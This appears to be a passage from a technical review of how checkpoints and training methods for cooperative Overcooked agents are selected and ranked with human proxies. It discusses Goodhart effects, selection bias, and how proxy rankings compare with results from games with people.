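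The effect in the first worked example is called regressional Goodhart. Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects on the difference between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the effect. If the proxy equals the true reward X plus independent normal noise Z, each extra point of proxy reward corresponds on average to var(X) / (var(X) + var(Z)) extra points of true reward. With h as X, and b and e together as Z, each extra point with the proxy corresponds on average to 100 / 225, or about 0.44, extra points with people.

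This fraction is always positive, so under regressional Goodhart alone, a higher proxy score still means a better agent on average. Gao and colleagues found that this did not hold in real optimisation. They studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Because asking people is expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" instead, and trained smaller models on its judgements to serve as proxies. In one experiment they generated n answers to a prompt and kept the one with the highest proxy score, which is the same rule as keeping the best of K checkpoints.

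As they selected harder, the gold score first rose and then fell. For selection from n answers, their data fitted the curve

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

The constants α and β are fitted to each proxy, and the score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues checked the formula with n up to 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since independent normal noise cannot cause one. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem.

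In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between the two forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A behaviour-cloned proxy is trained on the situations in a small number of recorded games. If a checkpoint regularly leads the proxy into other situations, its score depends on the proxy's extrapolations of what people would do there. An unusually high score may be a sign of this.

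The chatbot result is only a loose guide to Overcooked. Another network stood in for people, and the researchers were picking single answers rather than agents that play a whole game. Choosing from 50 candidates (d is about 1.7) is also much weaker selection than choosing from 60,000 (d is about 3.2). But in Overcooked too, a proxy could be a useful guide among ordinary candidates and a bad one among those with the highest scores.

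*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) connects this to the shape of the error distribution. In its model, as here, the measure is the goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are rare but much more common than huge successes, and the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values.

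A single checkpoint could produce a thick tail. Suppose 49 checkpoints follow the first worked example, and the last has learned a behavior that raises its score only with the proxy. The behavior adds 80 points to its proxy score, but the checkpoint is 20 points worse than average with people, so its proxy score is about 60 points above average. The best of the others will typically be about 34 points above average, so the last checkpoint would nearly always be selected. Proxy and human scores would still have a correlation of about 0.4 across all 50 checkpoints, so the agent with the best proxy score can be a bad choice even when the correlation across the whole set is decent.

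### When one method gets a larger search

Selection optimism also distorts comparisons between training methods if researchers choose from more checkpoints for one than for the other. With sd(p) at 15, the best of 10 checkpoints has an expected proxy score about 23 points above average, and the best of 100 about 37.6. The larger search therefore adds roughly 14.5 points to the proxy score even when the training methods are equally good, but only about 6.5 to the score with people. Those 6.5 points are a real improvement to the agent, but they come from the larger search rather than the training method.

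Teams can end up choosing from different numbers of candidates without intending to. If two teams each save a checkpoint every 10 million steps, the one that trains for 100 million steps has 10 candidates and the one that trains for a billion has 100. A new method may also go through many rounds of tuning while its baselines run with settings from an earlier paper.

Giving each method the same number of candidates isn't always enough to make the comparison fair. Suppose two methods are equally good on average and each has 50 checkpoints, but their proxy scores have standard deviations of 15 and 20. The best checkpoint of the more variable method will score about 11 points higher with the proxy than the best checkpoint of the other. If the extra variation is in b or e, none of that advantage will carry over to play with people.

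Cawley and Talbot found biases of this kind in ordinary machine learning. In one common procedure, researchers tune the hyperparameters once on all the data and then estimate the error by cross-validation with those settings fixed. The estimated error was lower than under a sound procedure on all 13 datasets, even though there were only two hyperparameters to tune. On a breast cancer dataset, the bias was 1.2 percentage points, while the three classifiers they compared differed by only about 0.2 points under a sound procedure.

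Another popular shortcut was to tune on five splits of the data and use the median settings for all of them. On the heart dataset, this overstated one classifier's performance by 1.0 percentage point and another's by 0.3. The bias differed significantly between these two classifiers on five of the 13 datasets. Cawley and Talbot found that the shortcut inflated scores most where the tuning criterion was least reliable, so it can distort comparisons between methods.

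Averaging over seeds doesn't remove the bias either; it only narrows the error bar. If a team keeps the best of 50 checkpoints from each of five runs and reports the mean of the five selection scores, the mean is too high because each score is.

*Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) shows that the bias grows with the number of candidates. According to the paper, making several decisions in sequence is likely to compound the bias, even where a single decision would do little harm. A team makes such a sequence of decisions when it uses one proxy to choose a partner pool, then the hyperparameters, then a seed and finally a checkpoint. The last choice may involve only a few candidates, but they all come from earlier rounds of selection with the same proxy.

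### Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent

The formulas assume K independent candidates, but checkpoints from one run are similar to each other. Two copies saved ten million steps apart may take nearly the same routes through the kitchen and work well with the same partners, so 50 of them offer less choice than 50 independent agents would.

As a rough illustration, suppose h and b each have a correlation of 0.75 between any two checkpoints in a run. Then only a quarter of each one's variance, or 25, distinguishes one checkpoint from another. The variance from sampling noise stays at 25 because each checkpoint plays its own test episodes. The standard deviation that matters for selection is now √75, or about 8.7. The proxy gain falls from 34 points to about 19.5, and the gain with people falls from 15 to about 6.5.

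Selection optimism also falls, from 19 points to 13, but a smaller share of the proxy gain carries over to people (a third instead of 44%) because luck accounts for more of the gain when the agents are similar. More test episodes are therefore most useful when the candidates come from a single run. Real checkpoints would not all be equally correlated, since neighbours resemble each other more than the first and last do.

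Overcooked scores also may not be normally distributed. Cooking time and walking distances limit how many soups a pair can deliver, so good checkpoints may score close to the maximum while a few failed ones score far lower. The best score is then closer to the average than the normal formula predicts. Checkpoints that exploit quirks of the proxy have the opposite effect, pushing the best score further above the average.

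### Choosing a model for conditions it has not met

The difference between e and b has a close parallel in domain generalisation, where researchers train an image classifier on several sources of data and want it to work on a source it has never seen, such as images from a different hospital. They cannot tune on the new source, much as the Overcooked teams usually cannot tune on people. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints in this setting is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that a method is incomplete if it doesn't specify how to make that choice.

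"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared nine training methods on seven collections of images, using three rules for selecting a model. The first rule picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training sources. The second leaves out each training source in turn and picks the settings that work best on the missing one. The third picks the model with the best accuracy on the test source itself. The paper includes this rule as an "oracle" but does not accept it as a valid benchmark. Every method got the same search of 20 random hyperparameter settings. The paper repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, in case one method had been lucky in its search. This took 45,900 trained networks.

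On the Colored MNIST dataset, which method looked better depended on the rule. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) and of invariant risk minimisation, which is meant to ignore cues that work in only some sources.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training sources | 52.0 | 51.8 |
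| Leave out one training source | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test source (oracle) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

The methods tie when their settings are chosen with images from the training sources, but invariant risk minimisation leads by almost 12 points when they are chosen with images from the test source. The search included settings that did well on the test source, but choosing with images from the training sources missed them.

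Colored MNIST is an extreme case. Averaged over all seven collections, ordinary training had an accuracy of 67.0% with the rule based on held-out training images and 68.9% with the oracle. On Rotated MNIST, where the sources show digits at different angles, it reached about 98% with every rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST differs because the source affects which label goes with an image. In the other collections, the images change but the correct label for a given image most likely does not.

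Replacing the proxy with people can cause either kind of change. If people only walk more slowly than the proxy, the same agent behaviour may still be the best. But if the proxy gives way in a corridor and people do not, the right action in the same kitchen state is different, as with the labels in Colored MNIST. This second kind of change is more likely to alter the ranking of checkpoints.

### Why image benchmarks held up, and whether cooperation would

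There is good evidence that selecting models on a shared test can do much less harm than the theory might suggest. Researchers had spent years choosing image classifiers by their scores on the same public test sets. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports how these models scored on new test sets for two of the benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, built by closely following the original procedures. The models ranked almost exactly the same on the new sets, and each percentage point gained on an old set corresponded to more than one point on the new one.

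*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) concluded that tuning on the test error had not led to overfitting on CIFAR-10. But *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that accuracy generally fell on new test sets, although the better models still scored higher.

Most of the drop behaved like the constant a in the simple model, and the differences between models were mostly real. The old tests even understated those differences, as the passive proxy does by showing only half of each difference. If human proxies worked the same way, the published scores would be too high or too low, but the choice of checkpoint would be sound.

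*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* proposes that similarity between models limits the overfitting caused by reusing a test set. It also lists other explanations from earlier work, such as analysts paying attention only to models that beat the previous best. Similarity should help with cooperators too, since checkpoints from one run share many of their mistakes, which leaves fewer differences for selection to exploit.

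I would still be cautious about applying the result to a changed partner, mainly because the new image sets came from the same kind of source as the old ones.

They therefore test whether models had been fitted to a particular sample of images. The equivalent in Overcooked would be to recruit new players in the same way, clone a new proxy by the same method and score the same checkpoints again. If the checkpoints ranked in the same order, they would not be fitted to one small set of recorded games, though they could still be fitted to the way researchers build clones.

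Partners also react to the agent, unlike images, which stay the same whichever classifier is used. Each of the agent's moves affects what its partner does next and which situations arise later, so a small difference between a clone and a person can grow over a 400-step episode, and by different amounts for different checkpoints. These differences between checkpoints are variation in b, which the new image sets were not designed to measure.

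How much the candidates differ in real quality also matters. A large difference in competence, such as the 5.9 soups between two versions of fictitious co-play in Strouse and colleagues' tests, may well persist with a different partner. But late checkpoints from a successful run may be nearly equal. If sd(h) in the first worked example were 3 points instead of 10, with everything else unchanged, the winner would still gain about 26 points with the proxy but less than 2 with people.

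## What tests with artificial partners reveal about proxies

Simulations can show how an agent's score changes when one artificial partner replaces another, but they cannot measure proxy-specific gain directly because they contain no people. If two agents swap ranks when the partner changes, at most one of the two rankings can match the ranking with people. A researcher who tested with only one of the partners would not see the reversal.

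### An agent that trained with the test partner

When Carroll and colleagues tested agents with H_proxy, their "gold standard" agent, which had trained with H_proxy, did better than the agent trained with BC. The two agents had the same learning algorithm, network design and hyperparameters. Carroll and colleagues plot the lead but give no numbers for it.

The lead is a rough estimate of how much an agent gains from access to one particular proxy. Even BC, though closely related to H_proxy, did not fully replace it.

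Some of the gold-standard agent's lead might still carry over to people. Carroll and colleagues chose an H_proxy that scored slightly higher than BC, so the gold-standard agent may have trained with a more competent partner and become a better player in general. Games with people, or with a clone that neither agent had trained with, would help to separate the two explanations, but the user study did not include the gold-standard agent.

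Checkpoint selection would probably gain less from H_proxy's quirks than this agent did, because selection can only choose among existing agents, while training adjusted this agent's parameters to H_proxy over millions of steps. The lead is therefore closer to an upper limit on what selection could gain by fitting to H_proxy than to a typical gain. It isn't a strict limit, because reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best way to play with a given partner.

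Even the gold-standard agent scored less with H_proxy than self-play agents did with their own copies. H_proxy plays imperfectly, which limits any partner's score, so a score that looks low may be close to the best possible.

### A planner with a slightly wrong model

Carroll and colleagues also tested planners, which search ahead for good moves instead of learning them. One planner used a clone to predict its partner's actions. Because the search took so much computing, they ran it on only two layouts, in games of 100 steps, and multiplied the scores by four. They also made the clones deterministic, so each clone always took its most probable action.

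The planner did well with H_proxy when it also used H_proxy for its predictions. When it used BC instead, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. If neither player acts randomly, a pair that returns to an earlier state can keep repeating the same moves.

Both BC and H_proxy predicted people's actions in the user study better than self-play agents did. But BC's errors in predicting H_proxy were enough to ruin the plan. Two clones can therefore be similarly good at predicting single actions and still be poor substitutes for each other as partners.

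The size of the failure is largely due to the set-up. Cooperators that had learned to play with a randomly varying BC did not collapse like this with H_proxy. However, multiplying the scores by four could hide part of the loss. If a loop began at step 50 of a 100-step game, the scaled score would correspond to 200 steps of useful play, but a real 400-step game would have had only 50.

### Clones and the range of human play

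Hidden-utility self-play (HSP), the method in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, trains an agent to cooperate with players who have their own preferences. Each training partner gets a private reward, such as extra points for putting onions in a pot or a penalty for picking them up. The researchers drew these rewards at random, trained 36 partners, kept a varied set of 18, and added 18 from Zhao and colleagues' maximum-entropy method (MEP).

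They compared HSP with MEP, fictitious co-play (FCP) and TrajDiv, another method that trains with a varied pool of partners. With the clones from Carroll and colleagues' code, HSP had a small lead on Asymmetric Advantages and roughly tied with the best of the others on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

The paper gives two reasons for the small differences. The first is that the researchers' own versions of the older methods were much stronger than the published ones. On Counter Circuit, the best published score with these clones was about 55, and their version of MEP scored about 110. Changes such as a network with memory and a larger partner pool doubled the score, while switching from MEP to HSP made almost no difference.

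The second reason is that the clones cannot imitate the range of human play. The researchers compared the clones' games with the recorded human games on three layouts. For each player in each game, they calculated the share of onions the player put in pots and the share of soups the player delivered. The clones' games covered only a narrow part of the human range.

One might expect this from a single clone of many people. If some players deliver every soup and others leave deliveries to their partner, a clone trained on both may end up somewhere in between. But two ratios describe play only coarsely, and the paper does not quantify the overlap.

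If the methods differ in ways that tests with narrow clones don't show, tests with other kinds of partner should show them. The researchers also tested the methods with scripted partners, which are simple hand-written players with one strong habit. The table gives scores on Counter Circuit, averaged over the two player positions.

| Test partner | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
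| Clones | 94.3 | 110.0 | 56.9 | 107.0 |
| Script that keeps putting onions on counters | 63.7 | 88.9 | 82.0 | 107.5 |
| Script that keeps putting dishes on counters | 57.0 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 78.5 |

FCP beats TrajDiv by 37 points with the clones but loses to it by 18 with the onion script. These are means over five seeds. The standard deviations with the onion script are about 9 and 13 points for the two methods, so luck could explain part of the reversal but probably not all of it. MEP and HSP score nearly the same with the clones, but HSP leads by 19 points with one script and 25 with the other. A researcher who chose a method by its score with the clones could easily have picked MEP.

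The largest difference appeared on Distant Tomato, a layout that offers both onion and tomato soup. Paired with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, HSP scored 278, while the other three methods scored between 16 and 23.

However, the scripts were a favourable test for HSP because their habits consist of the same kinds of event that the private rewards encourage or punish, such as picking up a dish or placing an onion. The researchers did check that the scripts behaved differently from HSP's training partners. But a fair test of how HSP would do with people would have to reflect how often people have such habits, and hardly anyone spends a whole game covering the counters with dishes.

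### Unit tests and average reward

An average score can also hide failures in rare situations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* adapts unit tests from software engineering, where a programmer specifies an unusual input and the output the program should give. Each of the paper's tests puts an agent in a situation where the right behaviour is obvious and checks whether the agent behaves that way within a time limit.

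Some tests concern the state of the kitchen, such as a finished soup left on a counter. Others involve an awkward partner, such as one who blocks the onion dispenser. A third group requires memory, because the agent has to notice that its partner has stopped playing or is acting at random, and then take over the partner's work. The researchers ran each test 50 times with varied starting positions.

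The researchers compared the results with a validation reward, the average score with 20 artificial partners. Ten were clones trained on games held out from the training partners, and ten were "theory of mind" models, which plan their moves but have human-like limits, such as pausing often or looking only a few tasks ahead. The study used four new layouts and five seeds per training method. Each run ended when the training reward had not improved for five million steps, so the validation partners did not determine when training stopped.

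When training episodes began from situations in recorded human games, agents generally did better on the unit tests, but their validation reward did not improve. It stayed the same if they had trained with clones and fell if they had trained with theory-of-mind models. A researcher who selected by validation reward would have had no reason to keep a change that helped agents cope with unusual situations.

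Validation reward and the unit tests also gave different results on whether mixing partners helps. Cooperators that trained with 10 clones and 10 theory-of-mind models got a much higher validation reward than those that trained with 20 clones, but did about equally well on the unit tests. The paper's explanation is that the validation partners, though individually new, were the same mixture of clones and theory-of-mind models as in the mixed training.

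All of this gain in reward came from one layout, Bottleneck, where the cooks often have to pass through a corridor wide enough for only one. The gain may be specific to the proxy, because the mixed group had practised with the theory-of-mind models and their way of yielding. But an agent that had become better at sharing corridors with any partner would produce the same result.

The paper's scores for the simulated humans show that an average can miss large differences between them. The best clones had a validation reward of 71.8 and the best-fitting theory-of-mind models 77.7, a difference of less than a third of the reward for one soup. On the tests of unusual kitchen states, the clones succeeded 21% of the time and the theory-of-mind models 81%.

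The measures sometimes agreed. Training with 20 clones instead of one improved both the unit-test scores and the validation reward, perhaps because it made the agents better players in general.

A better unit-test score does not prove that an agent plays better with people either. The researchers used these tests partly because their early games with people were too noisy to separate the agents without huge samples, and they did not check whether the tests predict agents' scores with people. The tests cover situations the researchers thought of, while the validation reward covers those that arise in play with 20 particular partners.

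Which agent is better depends on how often the unusual situations occur. Suppose one agent scores 5 points less in ordinary play but avoids a failure that lowers the score by 100 points. That agent is better by about 5 points per game if the situation comes up in one game in ten, but worse by about 3 if it comes up in one game in fifty. Neither measure shows how often it comes up in games with people.

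### Scoring agents that trained with a clone

Liang and colleagues excluded clone-trained cooperators from their main proxy results because such agents can easily exploit the test clone. In those results, the clone plays only with cooperators trained with artificial populations or with GAMMA models of those populations.

The exploitation could come from mistakes that the training clone and the test clone share. If both freeze in the same corner, a cooperator that learns to work around a frozen partner will score higher with both.

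An appendix compares the learning curves of a clone-trained cooperator and GAMMA-HA, which trained with partners from a generative model adjusted towards human play. With the held-out clone, GAMMA-HA learned faster on Counter Circuit, but its final score was no higher. With held-out self-play agents, it did better than the clone-trained cooperator. It also scored higher with people on both layouts, though the difference was significant on only one.

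Liang and colleagues consider the result with the held-out clone unsurprising, because the other cooperator had learned to exploit a clone. That is plausible, but the curves cannot prove it, because a clone-trained agent that was simply good at the game would also score well with a clone. The self-play agents were not a neutral test either, since GAMMA-HA had an advantage with them because its generative model first learned from an artificial population.

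### Unfamiliar states as a rival explanation

An agent can do badly with a proxy because it meets a situation that never came up in training, even if it doesn't have a wrong idea of how people behave. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation for their own results. Clones act more randomly than self-play agents, so training with a clone exposes a cooperator to a wider range of situations, and it might not matter whether the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, but accepted that training on enough different situations might recover most of the lost performance.

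Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested the idea with agents from separate training runs. They first illustrated it with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal, so he doesn't need to know which button Alice prefers. But when the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play and swapped partners, Bob often failed because he had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with a random Alice succeeded with every partner.

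In Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents in the usual way and ten more with varied starting states. The researchers collected these states by repeatedly pairing the agents with each other and storing every tenth state of their games, then started later training episodes from them. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves, so they had no opportunity to settle on shared habits with each other.

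| Layout | Usual training: with a copy | Usual training: with another agent | Varied starts: with a copy | Varied starts: with another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in the original game come largely from poor coverage of states, which makes the game unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The Forced Coordination results support this conclusion well, since the loss from changing partners fell from 61 points to 8. On Counter Circuit, the loss fell from 104 points to 44.

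The claim is too strong for Coordination Ring, where agents with varied starts still lost 71 points, about a quarter of their score, when they were paired with another agent. Both directions around the ring are equally good, and agents that have settled on different ones can still get in each other's way.

The test was also easier than playing with an unfamiliar partner, because the stored states came from games among the same agents that later served as test partners. This is reasonable for finding out why the agents fail, but a new partner could lead them into situations that the stored states don't cover.

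Varied starts helped much less in the new version of the game, where often only one cook can see which recipe the pair should make. On four of the six new layouts, agents with varied starts still had negative average scores when paired with other agents, because wrong deliveries lose points. Varied starts make an agent familiar with more states, but they don't teach it what a partner means by putting a tomato on a counter.

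These tests involved neither human proxies nor people, so they bear on H_proxy only indirectly. Results from one of Carroll and colleagues' planners suggest that unfamiliar states do not fully explain low scores with H_proxy. This planner recalculated the best joint plan after every step, from whatever state the pair had reached, so no state could be unfamiliar to it. It still scored far below the gold standard with H_proxy. Much of the loss seemed to come from planning for a partner who moves optimally, when H_proxy, like the people it imitates, was much slower.

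The unit-test study also found that varied starts did not increase validation reward. Its cooperators had trained with clones or theory-of-mind models, which may already have exposed them to many situations that a self-play agent never encounters.

### What a high proxy score measures

A high score with H_proxy probably means that an agent can cook efficiently and carry on from the situations H_proxy creates, including those that follow the clone's random moves when it gets stuck. Both abilities should be useful with people. An agent also scores higher if it adjusts to H_proxy's particular pace and routes, which helps with people only to the extent that they move in similar ways.

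A checkpoint's fit with the proxy may matter more late in training, when every checkpoint can already deliver soup. This is an inference from the results above, and none of the five studies measured it.

None of the five papers reports scoring all the checkpoints of a run with one human proxy, keeping the best, and testing that checkpoint with a different partner, which would be the most direct test of this way of choosing a checkpoint. None plots the scores of individual checkpoints with one proxy against their scores with a held-out partner either.

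The learning curves in Liang and colleagues' appendix come closest to testing this way of choosing a checkpoint, because they show how the same training methods score with two kinds of held-out partner during training. But the curves are averages over seeds, and Liang and colleagues do not use either kind of partner to choose a checkpoint there. Carroll and colleagues plot scores during training for agents trained with a clone, but only when those agents play with copies of themselves or with that same clone.

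The HSP researchers came close to running the experiment, but they compared methods rather than checkpoints. They used clones to compare ways of building the partner pool and found, for example, that keeping near-duplicate partners lowered the score on Counter Circuit from about 107 to about 84. They then tested HSP with scripted partners but did not report results for the rejected versions, one of which might have scored higher with those partners.

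Carroll and colleagues' five H_proxy models per layout would have been enough for a first test of checkpoints. If an agent became more closely fitted to one proxy late in training, its score with that proxy would keep rising while its score with the other four levelled off or fell. But all five models learned from the same games, so this test would reveal only fitting to the quirks of a single network. A fuller test would need clones of other players and partners of other kinds.

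### What artificial partners cannot establish

A larger and more varied set of test partners would expose more proxy-specific gain, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* proves that a suitable mixture of partners with private rewards exists, so the difficulty lies in finding it. For any margin of error, however small, there is a mixture in which the cooperator with the best average score comes within that margin of the best possible average score with people.

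The proof constructs the mixture of artificial partners from the human population. It divides all possible ways of playing into a fine grid and weights each grid point by the share of people whose play is closest to it. So a suitable mixture exists, but finding it this way requires the information about people that a proxy is supposed to replace.

The proof also covers only players whose choices depend on the current state of the game, so it leaves out people who adapt to an agent as they play. Even if one checkpoint scored higher than another with every artificial partner, it could score lower with people.

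## Whether rankings with proxies hold with people

When researchers test several training methods with a human proxy and then with people, the method that wins with the proxy usually wins with people too. The agreement is weaker when two methods perform similarly, and a proxy can miss a difference of one or two soups per game. Checkpoints from one run usually perform similarly too.

| Study | Participants | Layouts with people | Result with the proxy | Result with people | Lead with people |
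|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60, one agent each | 5 | Clone-trained agent ahead of self-play and population-based training | Same leader, by less; level with the best rival on two layouts | p = .01 over self-play |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114, several agents each | 5 | Fictitious co-play (FCP) first; clone-trained agent above self-play | FCP first; clone-trained agent level with population play; self-play last | About half a standard deviation over the clone-trained agent |
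| Liang and colleagues | 80, several agents each | 2 | GAMMA better than or equal to the population it models; GAMMA-HA level with the clone-trained agent | GAMMA ahead in all six such comparisons; GAMMA-HA first | 91 to 76 and 93 to 85 over the best baseline |
| *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* | 60, four agents each | 5 (three of them also with clones) | HSP and MEP level on Counter Circuit | HSP first on Counter Circuit | 157 to 136 |
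| Zhang and colleagues | 73, six agents each | 2 | Their method first, averaged over five layouts | Their method first on both layouts | Significant over every baseline |

The proxy and human tests often differ in more than the partner. The people in the 2019 study played with agents trained before the final retuning, so the human and proxy results come from different agents. Liang and colleagues drew a seed at random for each game with a person. Strouse and colleagues used games of 540 steps with artificial partners and 300 steps with people. The HSP researchers added seven idle steps before each of their agents' moves in games with people, because participants in earlier tests disliked partners so fast that they left a person little to do. Any of these differences could alter a score, or even a ranking, however well the proxy imitates people.

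### Where the proxy picked the right method

The best evidence in favour of proxies comes from fictitious co-play (FCP). With H_proxy, FCP beat self-play, population play and the clone-trained agent on every layout. Strouse and colleagues also tested the agents with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games, four on each layout, with a random sequence of agents and earned a bonus of ten cents per soup. FCP delivered significantly more soups with people than any of the other three agents, and did at least as well as each of them on every layout.

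The published test statistics give a rough idea of the size of these leads. Each agent played about 456 games with people, so the t value of 7.8 for FCP against the clone-trained agent corresponds to a lead of about half a standard deviation in soups per game. FCP led self-play by about 0.8 standard deviations and the version of FCP without earlier checkpoints by about 0.95.

The test with H_proxy should have favoured the clone-trained agent, because its training partner was a clone built from the other half of the same recordings. FCP still scored higher, and it used no human data in training, so its higher score is unlikely to come from having learned the quirks of human clones.

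The agents' behaviour suggests why the result carried over. People rarely moved, and FCP had trained with partners at every level of skill, including untrained ones. FCP also divided its work between the two pots about as evenly as people did. On a scale from 0 (equal use) to 1 (only one pot used), FCP scored 0.11 and people 0.14, while the other agents strongly preferred one pot. An agent that can work around a slow partner and use whichever pot is free should do well with both H_proxy and people.

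However, this study could not easily reveal a method that the proxy had wrongly rejected. Strouse and colleagues let scores with artificial partners guide their choice of agents, so a method that did badly with those partners might never have reached the human study, even if it suited people. The version without earlier checkpoints is a partial check, because they tested it despite its low scores and it did badly with people too.

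The GAMMA study provides six more comparisons. Liang and colleagues built a generative model from each of three populations of artificial partners, and compared a cooperator trained with the model to one trained with the population itself. With the proxy, the model helped or made no difference on every layout. With people, it raised the average score every time:

| Population | Counter Circuit: population → model | Multi-strategy Counter: population → model |
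|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 → 58 | 34 → 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 → 72 | 27 → 35 |
| Maximum entropy (MEP) | 76 → 81 | 64 → 88 |

CoMeDi builds a population of agents with mutually incompatible habits. Five of the six gains were statistically significant. The exception was MEP on Counter Circuit, where the difference was 5 points (p = .64 after correction for multiple tests).

The smallest p-value published in this study is about 10⁻¹¹³, which is too small for eighty people playing one game each with an agent to produce at the published standard errors. The analysis probably treated several related observations from the same person as independent, which would make the true uncertainty larger than the standard errors suggest. The gains of 30 points are probably real, but gains of 5 or 8 points are much less certain.

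More recent results agree with the earlier ones. Cross-environment co-play, the method from Zhang and colleagues, ranked first with agents from separate training runs, with clones and with people. Their 73 participants each played one 200-step game with each of six methods, on either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Chaudhary and colleagues report that their adversarial method did better with people than five others, including GAMMA.

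In all these studies, the winner was the method the researchers proposed. Researchers know their own method best and usually spend the most time getting it to work. If the new agent is a more competent cook than the baselines, it will win with almost any partner, and a crude proxy will rank it first as reliably as a good one. Agreement between the proxy and people about the winner is therefore weaker evidence for the proxy than it first appears.

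### Where people changed the ranking

A better test of a proxy is whether it can separate strong methods from each other. The HSP paper gives the clearest example because it reports scores for the same four methods with clones and with people on three layouts. The table averages these scores over the two player positions.

| Layout | Partner | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
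| Asymmetric Advantages | Clones | 243 | 248 | 242 | 259 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | People | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | Clones | 161 | 163 | 146 | 160 |
| Coordination Ring | People | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | Clones | 94 | 110 | 57 | 107 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |

On Counter Circuit, a researcher choosing by the clones' scores would have picked MEP, which led by 3 points. With people, HSP scored 21 points more than MEP, or about one extra soup per game. On Asymmetric Advantages, HSP led by 11 points with the clones, but that lead disappeared with people. The HSP researchers think every method had reached the maximum score there. The scores with people for that layout may also contain a copying error, since TrajDiv and HSP have identical means and standard deviations in one position.

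HSP seems to lead on Counter Circuit because it passes onions across the middle counter. One player puts onions on the counter and the other takes them from there to the pots, which saves both a walk around the kitchen. HSP could do this from either side, and passed onions more often with people than the other agents did. If the clones seldom offered or accepted onions this way, an agent that was good at it would not have scored higher with them.

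Scripted partners were better proxies for people than clones in some respects but not all. With the script that kept putting onions on counters, HSP led MEP by 19 points, close to its 21-point lead with people. But TrajDiv scored well above FCP with that script, whereas FCP scored higher with both clones and people.

Results with people differed even more from those with scripted partners on Distant Tomato, the layout with two kinds of soup. With the script that only put tomatoes in the pot, HSP had scored 278 and the other methods about 20. With people, HSP averaged 319 and the others between 322 and 336. The participants had instructions to score as high as they could, and onion soup was the faster choice. HSP handled tomatoes better and was the only agent that correctly added them to a pot that already had some, but people created this situation too rarely for the skill to raise its average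 score.

Only 12 people played on each layout. The volunteers were aged 18 to 30, and over 90% of them had never played Overcooked. Each played 24 scored games, six with each agent, so each agent's average on a layout comes from 72 games. The 21-point lead on Counter Circuit is large enough to take seriously, but a difference of 3 or 4 points in this table is not.

Proxy and human results disagree more in the GAMMA study. On Counter Circuit, GAMMA-HA, the version adjusted towards human play, scored about the same as the clone-trained cooperator when each played with a held-out clone. With people, GAMMA-HA scored 91 and the clone-trained cooperator 54, a difference of almost two soups. Liang and colleagues would have had no reason to prefer GAMMA-HA on this layout from the final proxy score alone. On Multi-strategy Counter, the scores with people were 93 and 85, which was not a significant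 difference.

### People adapt and the proxy does not

In the 2019 study, the clone-trained agent beat self-play by a wide margin when paired with H_proxy, but by a smaller margin when paired with people. With people, it beat its rivals on three of the five layouts and scored about the same as the best rival on the other two. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to get good results with awkward agents, which H_proxy cannot do because its behaviour is fixed.

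In Cramped Room, a self-play agent that had picked up a soup always tried to deliver it by the same route, even when the other player was blocking it and a different route was open. People noticed this and learned to keep clear. H_proxy has no memory of earlier collisions, so it can get in the way again on the next delivery. Sticking to one route therefore hurts performance more with H_proxy than with a person who has learned to expect it.

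The clone-trained agent benefits less from people adapting to it, because they have less to work around. It also never learned to make use of a partner who adapts, since the clone it trained with did not adapt.

Carroll and colleagues offer this explanation as a guess, and others would also fit. Retuning the simulated agents could have widened the simulated lead. Alternatively, the clone-trained agent may have lost part of an unfair advantage. It had trained with BC, which is closely related to H_proxy, so some of its skill may have been specific to clones.

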